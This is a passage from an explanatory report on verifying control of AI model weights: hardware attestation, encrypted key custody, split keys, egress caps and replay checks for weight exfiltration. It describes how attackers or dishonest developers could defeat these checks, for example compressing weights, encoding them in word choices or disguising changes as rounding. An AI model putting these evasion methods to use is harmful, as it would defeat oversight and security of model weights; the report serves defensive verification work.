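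A full custody record for Anthropic would also have to include records from every outside company that hosts its models. Anthropic offers its main models directly and through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it has national-security versions on Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds. The record would need to cover unreleased models too. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appears to be more powerful than the company's top model, Mythos, and that Anthropic does not plan to release.

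### How remote attestation works

A log usually requires the verifier to trust whoever runs the machines. Attestation is an attempt to replace some of that trust with evidence from the chip. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a version for large language models with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, a chip that does the heavy computing. Slightly simplified, it works like this:

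1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives the processor a secret signing key k. A matching public key lets anyone check the processor's signatures but not forge them.
2. The verifier, or someone acting for it, sends a random number r. This prevents the operator from reusing an old answer.
3. The processor computes a hash, s, of the software that it loads into the protected environment.
4. That software loads the weights and computes their hash, w. It then runs the requested job and computes a hash of the output, o. It also collects a signed report, g, on the NVIDIA chip's firmware and settings.
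5. The processor signs everything together: signature = Sign(k; r, s, w, o, g).
6. The verifier checks the signature and the random number. It compares s with the hash of the approved software, g with reference values from NVIDIA, and w with the hash in the developer's registry.

If everything matches and the hardware is sound, the verifier knows that a genuine processor ran the registered model with the approved software.

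The same method can record which model a derivative came from. When a developer fine-tunes or compresses a model, the signed report includes the hashes of both the old weights and the new ones. A chain of these reports could connect a customer's version to the original model. This would help verify pledges that cover every descendant of a model, but it works only for derivatives made on attested machines.

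Training data needed a different kind of hash. Large datasets stay on ordinary disks, and training software reads the records in random order, which would change an ordinary hash every time. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record dᵢ together with its position i and multiply the results:

fingerprint = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n)

Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so 3 × 5 × 7 and 7 × 3 × 5 both equal 105. Including each record's position exposes an operator who supplies one record in place of another. With the arithmetic used in the real calculation, nobody knows a practical way to find a different dataset with the same fingerprint.

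The measurements added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. Fingerprinting data record by record added much more, lengthening one analysis of a collection of books from 332 minutes to 577. When the whole collection fitted into protected memory, the difference was a few seconds. The largest language model tested had 8 billion weights, and the only one the researchers trained from scratch had 124 million. The results are encouraging, but a model with a trillion weights spread across many chips would be a much harder case.

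### What attestation leaves out

Attestation can show what a chip loaded, but not what other machines hold. In the design by Chantasantitam and colleagues, ordinary software under the operator's control saves the model to disk before the protected environment reads it. This works for proving which model produced an answer, but the operator can keep a usable copy of the weights unless they arrive encrypted and the key goes only to attested chips.

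The prover usually also owns the hardware. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat the current protections. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, and Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial chipmakers do the same. Excluding these attacks is reasonable for a company that rents computers from a large cloud provider and mainly fears hackers, but it leaves a serious gap when the prover has had the machines in its own building for years.

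Better chips might close some of the gap. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, after a workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, that such mechanisms need robust protection against tampering, potentially by states. Until that protection exists, inspectors would have to guard the attested machines with cameras and seals, and trust in the signatures would depend on how well the machines were guarded.

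### Convincing a rival state

A developer worried about thieves can choose its own locks, test them privately and keep the details secret, but none of this reassures a rival state. The rival has to believe that the design does what the developer claims, that the manufacturer built the chips to that design, and that nobody has opened them since.

RAND's proposed buildings would use formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a design meets its specification. A rival could check such a proof if the developer shared the design, but publishing the design might also help thieves. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the real building and its chips matched the design.

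The manufacturer is a bigger problem, because anyone who kept a copy of a chip's signing key could sign false reports that appear to come from that chip. Under an agreement between the United States and China, attestations from American data centres would probably depend on American chip designers, and China might suspect that Washington could pressure them. The United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips.

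Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips, much as the SL5 draft tells companies to test a sample before accepting a delivery. But if eight chips out of 100,000, enough for one server, had a secret weakness, a sample of 300 would have only about a 2% chance of including any of them. Even if it did, the inspectors might not recognise the weakness.

Strict security rules against insiders also give a verifier some evidence about the developer, because they make it harder for a dishonest developer to keep a secret copy. In a building that followed the SL5 draft, making one would probably require several custodians and guards to cooperate, and any of them might later talk. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. How much these help depends on whether staff can speak safely,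 which varies a lot between countries.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes keeping weights at a few sites under close monitoring, mainly so that inspectors know about every running copy of a model. Scher and Thiergart also suggest building data centres that both sides trust with their secrets.

Scher and Thiergart thought that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states, and that most of the methods they studied would need years of research. Their most optimistic estimate was for adding a secure processor to existing chips, perhaps inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to chips already in use. Where the technology isn't ready, they argued, physical inspections can often replace it.

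That is probably the most realistic approach for now, but it would still take time. The SL5 task force's target of 2028 or 2029 and RAND's view that suitable buildings are possible today both concern keeping attackers out. A rival would need more time to examine the design, test the chips and install its own seals.

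## Encrypted weights and control of the keys

Encryption could remove the need for a custody record to account for every copy of the weights. If the weights are readable only inside protected chips, and every file outside those chips is encrypted, someone who copies a file can't use it without the key. The prover can then account for the key instead of the encrypted copies, an approach called key custody.

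A common form of encryption uses a 256-bit key, which allows about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, far too many for anyone to try. But anyone who learns the key can read every copy of the encrypted file, including copies saved years earlier. Key custody is therefore most convincing if no person ever sees the key.

### How a chip gets the key

In outline, the system works like this:

1. A protected chip generates a random key k, which it will release only under the conditions in step 3.
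2. The chip encrypts the weights W to produce the file C = E(k, W). Only C leaves the chip, and the operator can store it on ordinary disks.
3. When a second chip needs to run the model, it sends an attestation showing which software it has loaded. The first chip checks this against a list of approved software.
4. If the software is on the list, the first chip encrypts k so that only the second chip can open it, and sends it over.
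5. The second chip decrypts the weights internally and runs the model. Only the outputs leave.
6. At the end of the job, the second chip erases k and the readable weights from its memory.

Whoever controls the approved list in step 3 controls the weights, because they could add a program that outputs them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes sharing that control by adding an extra processor to AI chips. The processor's rules can change only if enough named parties authorise the update. A verifier could be one of those parties.

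Data-centre chips can already do much of this, and the slowdown is shrinking. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on eight NVIDIA B200 chips with the protections on and off, and found that the protections slowed inference by 1% to 3%. Both work for a company in this business. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a slowdown of 11% to 38% in one test on an older chip. Settings may explain part of the difference, since Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 30% to 40% before they tuned the software. Their study measured speed and assumed the protections were secure, so it doesn't address the physical attacks that have defeated such protections.

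### Binding a model to one device

A developer can also lock a model to a particular machine. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) presents a design for doing this on phones, robots and other small devices whose main processor and AI processor share memory. To show why such devices need it, Naskar extracted three small models from the memory of an NVIDIA Jetson board, recovering every byte of the weights. The extraction required administrator rights but no software flaw.

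Tessera uses a public key and a private key for each device. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it.

1. The manufacturer burns the private key into the chip and puts the public key in a certificate.
2. The developer picks a random 256-bit key k and encrypts the weights with it.
3. The developer uses the device's public key to lock a small package containing k and a hash that identifies the approved app.
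4. A protected part of the chip opens the package and checks the app against the hash. It then passes k to a decryption circuit that ordinary software can't reach.
5. The circuit decrypts the weights 64 bytes at a time, as the AI processor asks for them. The readable weights exist only in the chip's internal memory, and the chip wipes them before another program takes over.

The encrypted file and the package won't work if the owner copies them to a second device, because that device has a different private key.

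The design should be fast because the circuit does most of its work while it waits for data. It decrypts a block by combining it with a string of random-looking bits, which it computes from k and the block's address in memory. On one Intel processor, computing these bits took 4.2 nanoseconds and fetching data from memory took 71.6, so the bits would be ready long before the data. Naskar projects that Tessera would reduce memory speed by only 1.6%, but this is an idealised best case, and nobody has built the chip.

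One encrypted file can hold at most 2³² blocks of 64 bytes, or about 275 gigabytes, so Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would need six files, a minor inconvenience. A more serious limitation is that Naskar excludes attackers who open the chip, disturb its power supply or tamper with it at the factory. A manufacturer that kept a copy of the private key could also open the package.

Tessera restricts the device's owner but not the developer. The developer had the readable weights before encrypting them and chose k, so it can make packages for as many other devices as it likes. A verifier would need some other way to know how many packages exist.

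Binding a model to a device is harder without special hardware. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) notes that even encrypted weights need a secret key stored somewhere, and that most existing protections require special hardware. It examines ways to derive a device's key from tiny manufacturing differences in its standard parts. This might let developers add protection to devices people already own, but several problems must be solved before anyone could rely on it.

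### Splitting the key between rivals

Two states may not trust each other, or any single company, to hold the key. They can divide it among n holders so that any m of them, but no fewer, can use it together. Cryptographers call this a threshold scheme, and the best-known version is Shamir's secret sharing.

Suppose states A and B and a neutral party want any two of the three to be able to unlock a model. They hide the key k in a straight line:

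f(x) = k + ax

If k is 7 and the random slope a is 5, then state A receives f(1) = 12, state B receives f(2) = 17 and the neutral party receives f(3) = 22. Two points determine a line, so A and the neutral party can calculate the slope, (22 − 12)/(3 − 1) = 5, and then the key, 12 − 5 = 7. State A alone knows only one point, and every possible key has a line that passes through it. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key. To require three holders instead of two, the parties would use a curve that takes three points to determine.

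The choice of threshold decides what happens when something goes wrong.

| Event | Any two of three can unlock | All three must unlock |
|---|---|---|
| State B walks out | A and the neutral party can carry on without B | Nobody can unlock the model |
| The neutral party loses its share | A and B can still unlock it together | Nobody can ever unlock it again |
| State A bribes the neutral party | A can unlock it without B's consent | A still needs B |
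| A and B agree to ignore the neutral party | They can unlock it | They still need the neutral party |

No threshold can both give B a veto and protect against B losing its share. If the neutral party can stand in for a state that has lost its share, it can also do so for a state that refuses to take part.

Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) describes an online election that the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional body for cryptographers, had to void. The association had divided the decryption key among three trustees and required all three to decrypt the result, but one of them lost his part. It chose a two-of-three rule for the rerun. A reader of the blog pointed out that any two trustees could then collude, which the original rule had prevented.

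If B walks out while the model is running, the chips already have the key. The chips could erase it every midnight and require new approval. Under the all-three rule, B could then leave at noon and know that the model would stop that night. But if the data centre is in A's territory, A would have 12 hours to break open a chip and extract the key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each chip in an enclosure that wipes its secrets when it detects tampering. Petrie and Aarne distinguish this from a cheaper enclosure that only shows evidence of tampering afterwards. The cheaper kind might deter a state that wants to hide its cheating, but it wouldn't stop one that no longer cares about being caught.

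Whoever splits a key into shares has seen the whole key, so if A generated k and handed out the shares, it could keep a copy of k. An attested chip could generate and split the key instead, or the parties could create it jointly. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), three sites each contribute to a shared public key and keep their own part of the private key secret, so the whole private key never exists in one place.

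The parties should also use a new key for each model. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) analyses key holders who might sell access, and shows that if they keep using the same key, a single leak exposes everything they later encrypt with it. New keys limit the damage, but someone who saved an encrypted model and later obtains its original key can still read it.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) makes the most ambitious proposal for a split key. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Nine founding countries would each hold part of the encrypted weights and, "if technically feasible", nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds agreed. The aim is to stop the United States from taking over the project once it succeeds. Another posting of the proposal,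 *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, suggests Shamir's method.

Under this plan, the United States would have 52% of the votes, and major decisions would need two-thirds, so it could block any of them. But if each country held one equal share of the key, any six of the other eight could unlock the weights without the United States. The founders would have to decide whether to allow that.

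### Secure weight modules

Current protected chips may not be strong enough for keys that rival states want. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks projects in AI security, drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. It ranks a secure weight module eighth in importance. This sealed device would store a model's weights and do all the computing that uses them.

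Gekker and colleagues think that trusted execution environments are inadequate against the most capable states because they rely on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. They propose a module with no operating system or other general-purpose software. It would accept only a few fixed commands, such as a request to run the model on some text, and its circuits would have no instruction for copying the weights out. The owner would store the weights in write-once memory, and fixed connections would keep them separate from inputs and outputs. A second circuit would watch for invalid operations. Such a simple device might also be easier to verify mathematically than an ordinary AI chip.

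The module is still a concept. Banks and certificate authorities keep keys in tamper-resistant boxes, but those contain fairly simple chips, whereas this module would need a powerful AI processor. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that developing tamper resistance against the strongest states would take 18 months to four years, and they expect the complete module to be several years from production. They also leave open who would hold the keys. The manufacturer usually holds them for today's chips, an arrangement a rival state would be unlikely to accept.

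The module is designed only for inference, so somebody has to train the model elsewhere and load the weights into it. It would be useful for running a finished model, but it would not show where the weights came from.

### Weights built into silicon

The extreme form of this idea is to build the weights permanently into a chip's circuits, which is already possible for small models. According to *Ankhdjet* (2026), the company Taalas has made a chip with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B built in, and can make a chip for another model by changing only two of the manufacturing patterns.

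Chips with built-in weights have an advantage for arms control, because inspectors can count them. But these chips have no key to withhold, so anyone who steals one has a working model. Someone with the chip could also read the weights from its circuits. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) estimates that this would cost 25 times as much as extracting weights stored in software, a cost that might not deter a state. The factory also needs the weights in the form of a circuit layout, so the design files are another copy to account for.

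Chips with built-in weights become obsolete when the developer changes the model. *Exstill* (2026) tries to avoid this by building in only the model's architecture and loading the weights separately. This makes updates much easier, but it means the weights are again stored in a file.

### Whether a readable copy ever existed

All these methods except the built-in chips assume that no readable copy of the weights has ever existed outside the protected hardware. If a developer saved even one unencrypted checkpoint to an ordinary disk, that copy will still work no matter how well everyone guards the key to the encrypted copies.

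During normal training, the developer's engineers can open, and therefore copy, every checkpoint. If the developer encrypts everything on the last day and gives the key to a neutral party, the verifier learns that the declared files are encrypted, but not whether the developer copied the weights before then.

The premise is much easier to satisfy when the prover received the model from someone else. In the hospital example, the developer encrypts the licensed weights before sending them and locks the key to the hospital's machines, so the hospital never has a readable copy unless it breaks the hardware's security. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the hospital has not passed on a usable model. The developer's own copies don't matter because the developer is the verifier. Key custody would also suit a state that hosts an ally's model, for the same reason.

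### Training inside the boundary

To prove the same about itself, a developer would have to train the model inside the protected hardware, starting from the first random weights. The chips would generate the key before training began and encrypt every checkpoint before it reached a disk. Fine-tuning, testing and compression would have to happen inside too. Gekker and colleagues point out that work on protected hardware has so far focused mainly on inference.

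Scale is one difficulty. Asad and Grunseid found that protection slowed training by 10% to 13% for models of about 40 billion weights, on a single machine with eight chips. A frontier model needs thousands of machines, and NVIDIA's protected mode blocks the usual method of sending data directly from one machine's AI chips to another's. The data has to pass through the main processors instead, where encryption limits it to about 10 gigabytes per second for each chip, about a fifth of what a typical 400-gigabit network card can carry.

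NVIDIA says its newer Vera Rubin system extends the protection across all 72 AI chips in a rack, and VentureBeat calls it the first platform to do so. But a training run on 100,000 chips would need about 1,400 of these racks, and the connections between them would also need protection.

A developer could run only the most important steps in protected hardware and send the heavy calculations to ordinary chips. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) takes this approach on the grounds that full training in protected processors is impractical for large models. The protected hardware checks a random sample of the calculations by repeating them. This can show that the training followed agreed rules, but it can't keep the weights secret from the developer, because the ordinary chips need access to them.

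The other difficulty is that the developer's engineers constantly inspect training runs to find faults, and NVIDIA's protected mode deliberately disables some of the tools they use. They also change the training code often. The verifier would have to approve every version, since one hidden command could write the weights to an ordinary disk. To check each version properly, the verifier would need to read the code, which is among the developer's most valuable secrets.

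### Locking models that do not exist yet

Supporters of key custody can reasonably answer that an agreement doesn't have to cover models that already exist. States could require protected training for more capable models and accept that readable copies of today's models may exist. If models keep improving quickly, the older copies will matter less.

That is the best use of key custody against a developer, but the hardware will take years to roll out. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build their extra processor into the leading chips, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding the processor to existing chips would be faster but probably less secure.

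The agreement would also have to define "new model" carefully. Developers often continue training from an existing checkpoint, and if a readable copy of that checkpoint exists, the developer can repeat the later training outside the protected hardware. A verifier should therefore insist that a locked model start from random weights or from an earlier model that was locked from the beginning. Old models can also remain dangerous after better ones appear. If states already consider a model too dangerous to exist, locking its successors will not secure or delete any copies that somebody may have kept.

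## Limiting how much data can leave

A developer can make readable weights hard to take out of a building by limiting how much data leaves. An egress limit is an enforced cap on the data that can leave a facility or network in a given time. It can work without identifying the weights or keeping intruders out. If the only cable out of a building carries at most 10 gigabytes a day, sending a 1-terabyte file through it takes at least 100 days.

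Capping outbound data can help protect model weights because they are much larger than what the model normally sends out. A 500-word page takes up about 3 kilobytes, so a 1-terabyte weight file is as large as about 333 million pages. Most organisations can't protect their secrets this way, because a password or a folder of emails would fit under any practical cap.

### The original proposal

Greenblatt made the case for such caps in Redwood Research's 2024 post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. The post argued that a developer's best model would probably not generate vastly more text than it was trained on, because a developer expecting that much use would do better to spend more on training. Also, most of the text a model processes comes from users and never has to go back out.

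Greenblatt imagined an extreme case in which GPT-6 has 100 terabytes of weights and writes a short book for everyone on Earth. Eight billion books of 100,000 tokens come to 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. Compressed very well, to 0.1 bits per token, they would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

The comparison looks much less favourable in 2026. Rinberg's *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) guesses that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about 1 terabyte. A cap high enough to allow all that text would also allow the weights to leave in a day. Both figures are rough, and the text comes from several models at several sites. But a reader who used other companies' figures got a similar ratio, with 1 to 10 terabytes of text per data centre per day and models of 1 to 10 terabytes.

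### How long the weights would take to leave

The number of days T needed to send the weights is

T = S / (c × E × u)

Here S is the file size, E is the amount of data that can leave per day, and u is the share of E that someone could use to send out the weights unnoticed. The compression factor c is how many times smaller the file becomes, so c = 14 means the file shrinks to one-fourteenth of its original size. Brown and colleagues use a similar formula but define c as the fraction that remains, such as 1/32, and multiply by it.

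For the 1-terabyte example, the formula gives these times:

| Cap | Compression | All outgoing data usable | A tenth usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB a day | None | 1 day | 10 days |
| 1,000 GB a day | 14 times | 1.7 hours | 17 hours |
| 10 GB a day | None | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| 10 GB a day | 14 times | 7 days | 71 days |

Fourteen-fold compression is a pessimistic assumption for the example file, which already stores each weight in 8 bits. Compressing it that far would leave about 0.57 bits per weight. At that level, Brown and colleagues' smaller model lost 8 points on its knowledge test.

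A delay helps only if somebody is looking for the theft. If the chance of noticing it is p each day, a thief who needs T days finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. Brown and colleagues assume that p is 0.1%, which would give the thief in the last row, who needs 71 days, a 93% chance of finishing unnoticed. If p were 5%, the chance would fall to 3%.

E also has to include every site that holds the weights. If 20 sites each have a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who had broken into all of them could take a different piece from each and remove 200 gigabytes a day. Greenblatt suggested regularly reshuffling the weights in ways that don't affect the model's answers, so that pieces taken at different times would not fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could easily undo this for one layer, although recovering a whole model was much harder. Reshuffling would not hinder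 a dishonest developer, because the developer knows how it reshuffled the weights.

A developer can also use a much larger share of the traffic than a thief can. A thief who tampers with answers to real customers has to keep them readable, or the customers will complain. A developer could invent customers and send them anything. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg and colleagues, 2025) recommends blocking any outgoing message that doesn't match an incoming request, but invented customers can send requests too. A verifier who distrusts the developer should therefore set u to 1.

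### Compressing the answers

The cap can't be lower than the amount of data customers need. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) uses 10,000 tokens per second as a rough upper figure for one chip running the open model DeepSeek-R1. At 2 bytes per token, that is 1.7 gigabytes a day, so a daily cap of 10 gigabytes would cover the text from only about six fully busy chips.

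Greenblatt proposed compressing the answers with the help of a second, weaker model that the developer doesn't mind losing.

1. The developer puts one copy of the weak model inside the capped area and another outside.
2. The strong model writes an answer inside. At each token, the weak model estimates the probability p of the token that the strong model chose.
3. Software encodes the token in about −log₂ p bits. A token that the weak model thought 90% likely takes 0.15 bits, and one it thought 1% likely takes 6.6.
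4. The copy outside makes the same predictions, so it can turn the bits back into the exact answer.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) studies how far such compression can go. According to Rinberg's post about the work, this method reduced real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size, or 9% when the weak model had add-ons trained for particular subjects. At 9%, a developer could lower a cap of 1,000 gigabytes a day to 90, and the uncompressed weights would then take 11 days to leave. But a thief who could make the weights 14 times smaller could still get them out in 19 hours, which would roughly cancel the developer's gain from compressing text.

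Shorter answers would reduce the data further. Asking the model to rewrite its answers to maths and coding problems as briefly as possible, and then compressing them, reduced them to about 3% of their original size. In the most extreme version, a small model attempts the problem and asks the large one ten yes-or-no questions. Only the answers leave, which takes 10 bits, compared with about 18,000 bits for a typical full answer to a competition maths problem. This closed between 7% and 72% of the performance gap between the two models, depending on the test, which is impressive for 10 bits but too unreliable for a commercial service.

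### Images, video and agents

Text is the easiest output to cap. Brown and colleagues estimated how much data an average user would receive with richer outputs. They assumed that a thief controlled 200,000 accounts and could use a tenth of the data sent to them. Under these assumptions, stealing a 3.6-terabyte model would take the following times.

| Daily output per user | Data per user | Time to send the weights | With 14-fold compression |
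|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 30 KB | 16 years | 14 months |
| The same plus one image | 1.5 MB | 118 days | 8 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 30 MB | 6 days | 10 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 4 hours | 16 minutes |

A developer can avoid some of this by generating images, speech and video on separate machines. The language model then sends those machines only text, and the cap applies to that text. This doesn't work if a single model produces everything, because its weights must be on the machines that output the large files.

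Video may also be less of a problem when traffic is measured per machine rather than per user. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran different kinds of model on a small cluster, image generation produced the most network traffic, with bursts of about 700 kilobytes per second. Video generation took so much computing that the machines sent less data.

Agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, also need a looser cap. Rinberg estimated that about 20 colleagues in AI safety, using agents and other software connected to AI models, received a total of 5 gigabytes of output a week. That is roughly 36 megabytes per person per day, or 1,200 times Brown and colleagues' figure for a text user. They sent in about 20 times as much as they received, but incoming data doesn't count towards the cap. An agent working inside the capped area could keep its reasoning and drafts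 there and send out only the result.

Caps do little to protect the small add-ons that adapt a model to one customer. In Rinberg's example, a 100-megabyte add-on could leave in 2.4 hours through a connection that allows 1 gigabyte a day.

### What developers have adopted

Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them preliminary and more experimental than the company's other controls. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits low enough that even someone who had otherwise broken into its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. It also thought it might one day need to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Anthropic reported that setting limits had a more immediate benefit because it forced the company to find out how data was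 leaving its systems.

Anthropic has not published the size of its caps, so outsiders can't use them in the formula. In February 2026, Anthropic said only that the caps made moving "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The caps were still on the August list of controls that rud.is describes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. This leaves fewer connections to watch but doesn't limit how much data the approved ones can carry.

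The SL5 draft standard of March 2026 goes further. Its hardware cap is meant to hold even if nobody detects the theft. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they require other controls where that isn't true. The condition is easier to meet in their intended setting, where a model mainly does research inside the company. Its outputs go to a wider internal network that has no outside connection, and staff can remove the model's reasoning or combine results before sending them. The draft doesn't set a number for the cap.

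Other developers have disclosed little comparable. The draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind, with a caveat that contributors may not endorse everything in it. The draft contains no information on whether either company caps its outgoing data.

### When a cap counts as evidence

A verifier who suspects the developer needs to know the total amount of data that has left, because a slow transfer is good enough for a developer that is in no hurry. Let X be all the data that has left since the first checkpoint. If

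X < S / c

where c is the greatest compression anyone could achieve, then no complete copy of the weights can have left through the monitored cables. This is one of the few ways to obtain positive evidence of non-transfer.

With the 1-terabyte file and 14-fold compression, the threshold is about 71 gigabytes. Suppose the developer trains the model for 90 days under a cap of 0.5 gigabytes a day. At most 45 gigabytes can leave, which is below the threshold. If the developer then starts a service that sends out 10 gigabytes a day, the total passes the threshold on the third day, and from then on the verifier has to inspect the data's contents. The threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of c, and a smaller model trained to imitate the first could be sent out without reaching it.

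The calculation depends on finding every cable. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype for checking whether chips are training a model, the developer must attest that the monitoring covers every link between machines and that nobody has altered the measurements. In the weakest version, the verifier trusts the developer on both. Greenblatt suggested a building that would be easier to check, with thick concrete walls, shielding against radio signals, and a single entrance for people, power and data. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden cables, preferably before the walls were finished.

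The developer must also be unable to raise the cap by itself. The two sides could each install a limiter on the same cable, one after the other. Traffic could never exceed the lower of the two settings, so neither side would have to trust the other's device. Greenblatt also proposed splitting the signal in the fibre-optic cable and sending it to several independent counters built from different hardware. These devices can be very simple, and they don't need to read the messages, so the developer can encrypt its traffic first. This makes a cap less intrusive than most inspections, but the counters have to allow for information hidden in the timing of messages.

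Like custody records, the limiters have to start before the first checkpoint, because a connection that carries 1,000 gigabytes a day could let out 60 terabytes in 60 days. The parties also need a tighter limit than one designed to prevent training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that 1 megabyte per second between machines was too slow to complete their training runs in a reasonable time, but at that speed the 1-terabyte file could leave in 12 days. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a transfer time of 10 hours might discourage training across groups of chips but would be far too short to protect weights.

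Limiting the data sent over cables doesn't stop someone from carrying weights out on a memory card. Greenblatt would have guards search and scan everyone leaving, let staff work only in groups of five who watch each other, and allow no equipment out. Greenblatt gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply ensuring that thieves would have to get past the building's physical security, and a 60% chance of being a useful defence without such a guarantee. Those estimates were for thieves. If the developer is the suspect, the verifier would need its own people at the door, because the developer employs the guards.

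### Why a cap does not protect a key

Egress limits work because the weights are large, but encryption replaces that large secret with a small key. No cap that lets a useful service operate could keep the key from leaving. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a 32-byte key can leave in less than a thousandth of a second. It would fit in one sentence of an answer, and an employee could write it on a scrap of paper.

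The building's cap on outgoing data protects very little if somebody outside already has the encrypted weights, because a thief then needs only the 32-byte key. Key custody allows encrypted copies to spread, so the two methods work well together only if the encrypted file also stays behind the cap. A thief then has to get both the key and the terabyte of encrypted weights out.

This problem arises in the SL5 draft when a company moves a model between buildings on encrypted disks. If someone copies a disk on the way, the security of the weights depends entirely on the key. Thiergart and colleagues require physical safeguards for the disks, and they want the AI chips to keep their keys in a component that the rest of the computer can't read. Both precautions are sensible, but a verifier should still count each encrypted disk as a copy of the weights and follow it to its destination.

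A licensed model's encrypted file has to leave the developer's building. If a hospital stores the file on its own disks, the developer's egress limit no longer protects that copy. An egress limit at the hospital could still slow down someone who had broken into a chip and was sending out readable weights, but it would not stop them from sending out the decryption key.

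## Checking what the outgoing data contains

A cap on outgoing data no longer proves non-transfer once the total sent exceeds the size of the compressed weights, which in the last example happened on the third day of public service. From then on, the verifier has to establish whether the 10 gigabytes that leave each day contain only answers. Reading them isn't enough, because someone who controls the server could encode pieces of the weights in the choice between equally plausible words, for an accomplice to recover.

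Simple filters can catch crude attempts to smuggle out weights, such as answers full of long strings of numbers. Rinberg and colleagues point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a capable adversary can write text that passes these filters. They propose checking how the server chose each word.

### Replaying an answer

A language model computes a score lᵢ for each possible next token i. In a common method, the software then adds a random number gᵢ to each score and outputs the token with the highest total:

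chosen token = the i with the largest lᵢ/T + gᵢ

T is the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common when raised. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, which gives each token exactly the probability the model assigned to it. The software calculates the random numbers from a short number called a seed, so anyone with the same seed gets the same ones.

Suppose the scores for "mat", "rug" and "floor", after dividing by T, are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2. The seed gives 0.3, 1.1 and 0.5. The totals are 2.3, 2.6 and 0.7, so the server should output "rug". If it sends "mat" instead, a verifier with the seed can spot the mismatch, even though "mat" was the more likely word.

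1. The server commits to a seed before answering, and a log records the prompt, the seed and the answer.
2. A trusted machine with the same model picks logged answers at random.
3. It runs each prompt and answer through the model in a single pass, which gives the scores at every position.
4. At each position, it works out which token the seed prescribes and compares that with the token the server sent.

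The trusted machine continues from the server's actual text, so one mismatch doesn't distort the rest of the comparison. Reading a finished answer this way is also about three to five times faster than generating it.

Who chooses the seeds and what the software does matter more when the developer is the suspect. A developer that could pick its own seeds could use them to encode information in the prescribed words, and the replay would still match. The replay would also match if the approved software were designed to send out the weights. A rival therefore needs to help choose the seeds and inspect the software.

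### Why honest servers produce mismatches

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. If a machine keeps four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000 + 0.8, which rounds to 1,001. AI chips add numbers in a different order depending on, for example, how many requests they are handling at once. This slightly shifts the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, so when two tokens are nearly tied, the model can choose a different one.

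Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times. At about 95% of points in the output, every answer that had reached that point continued with the same token. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, the figure was 99.8%, so much of the variation in 4o-mini's answers probably came from running on a busy commercial service.

### How much data could hide in the rounding

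An adversary can disguise deliberate changes as rounding errors. Rinberg and colleagues bound how much information these changes could carry by counting the tokens that the verifier would accept at each position. A position can carry no hidden information if the verifier would accept only one token, and at most one bit if it would accept two.

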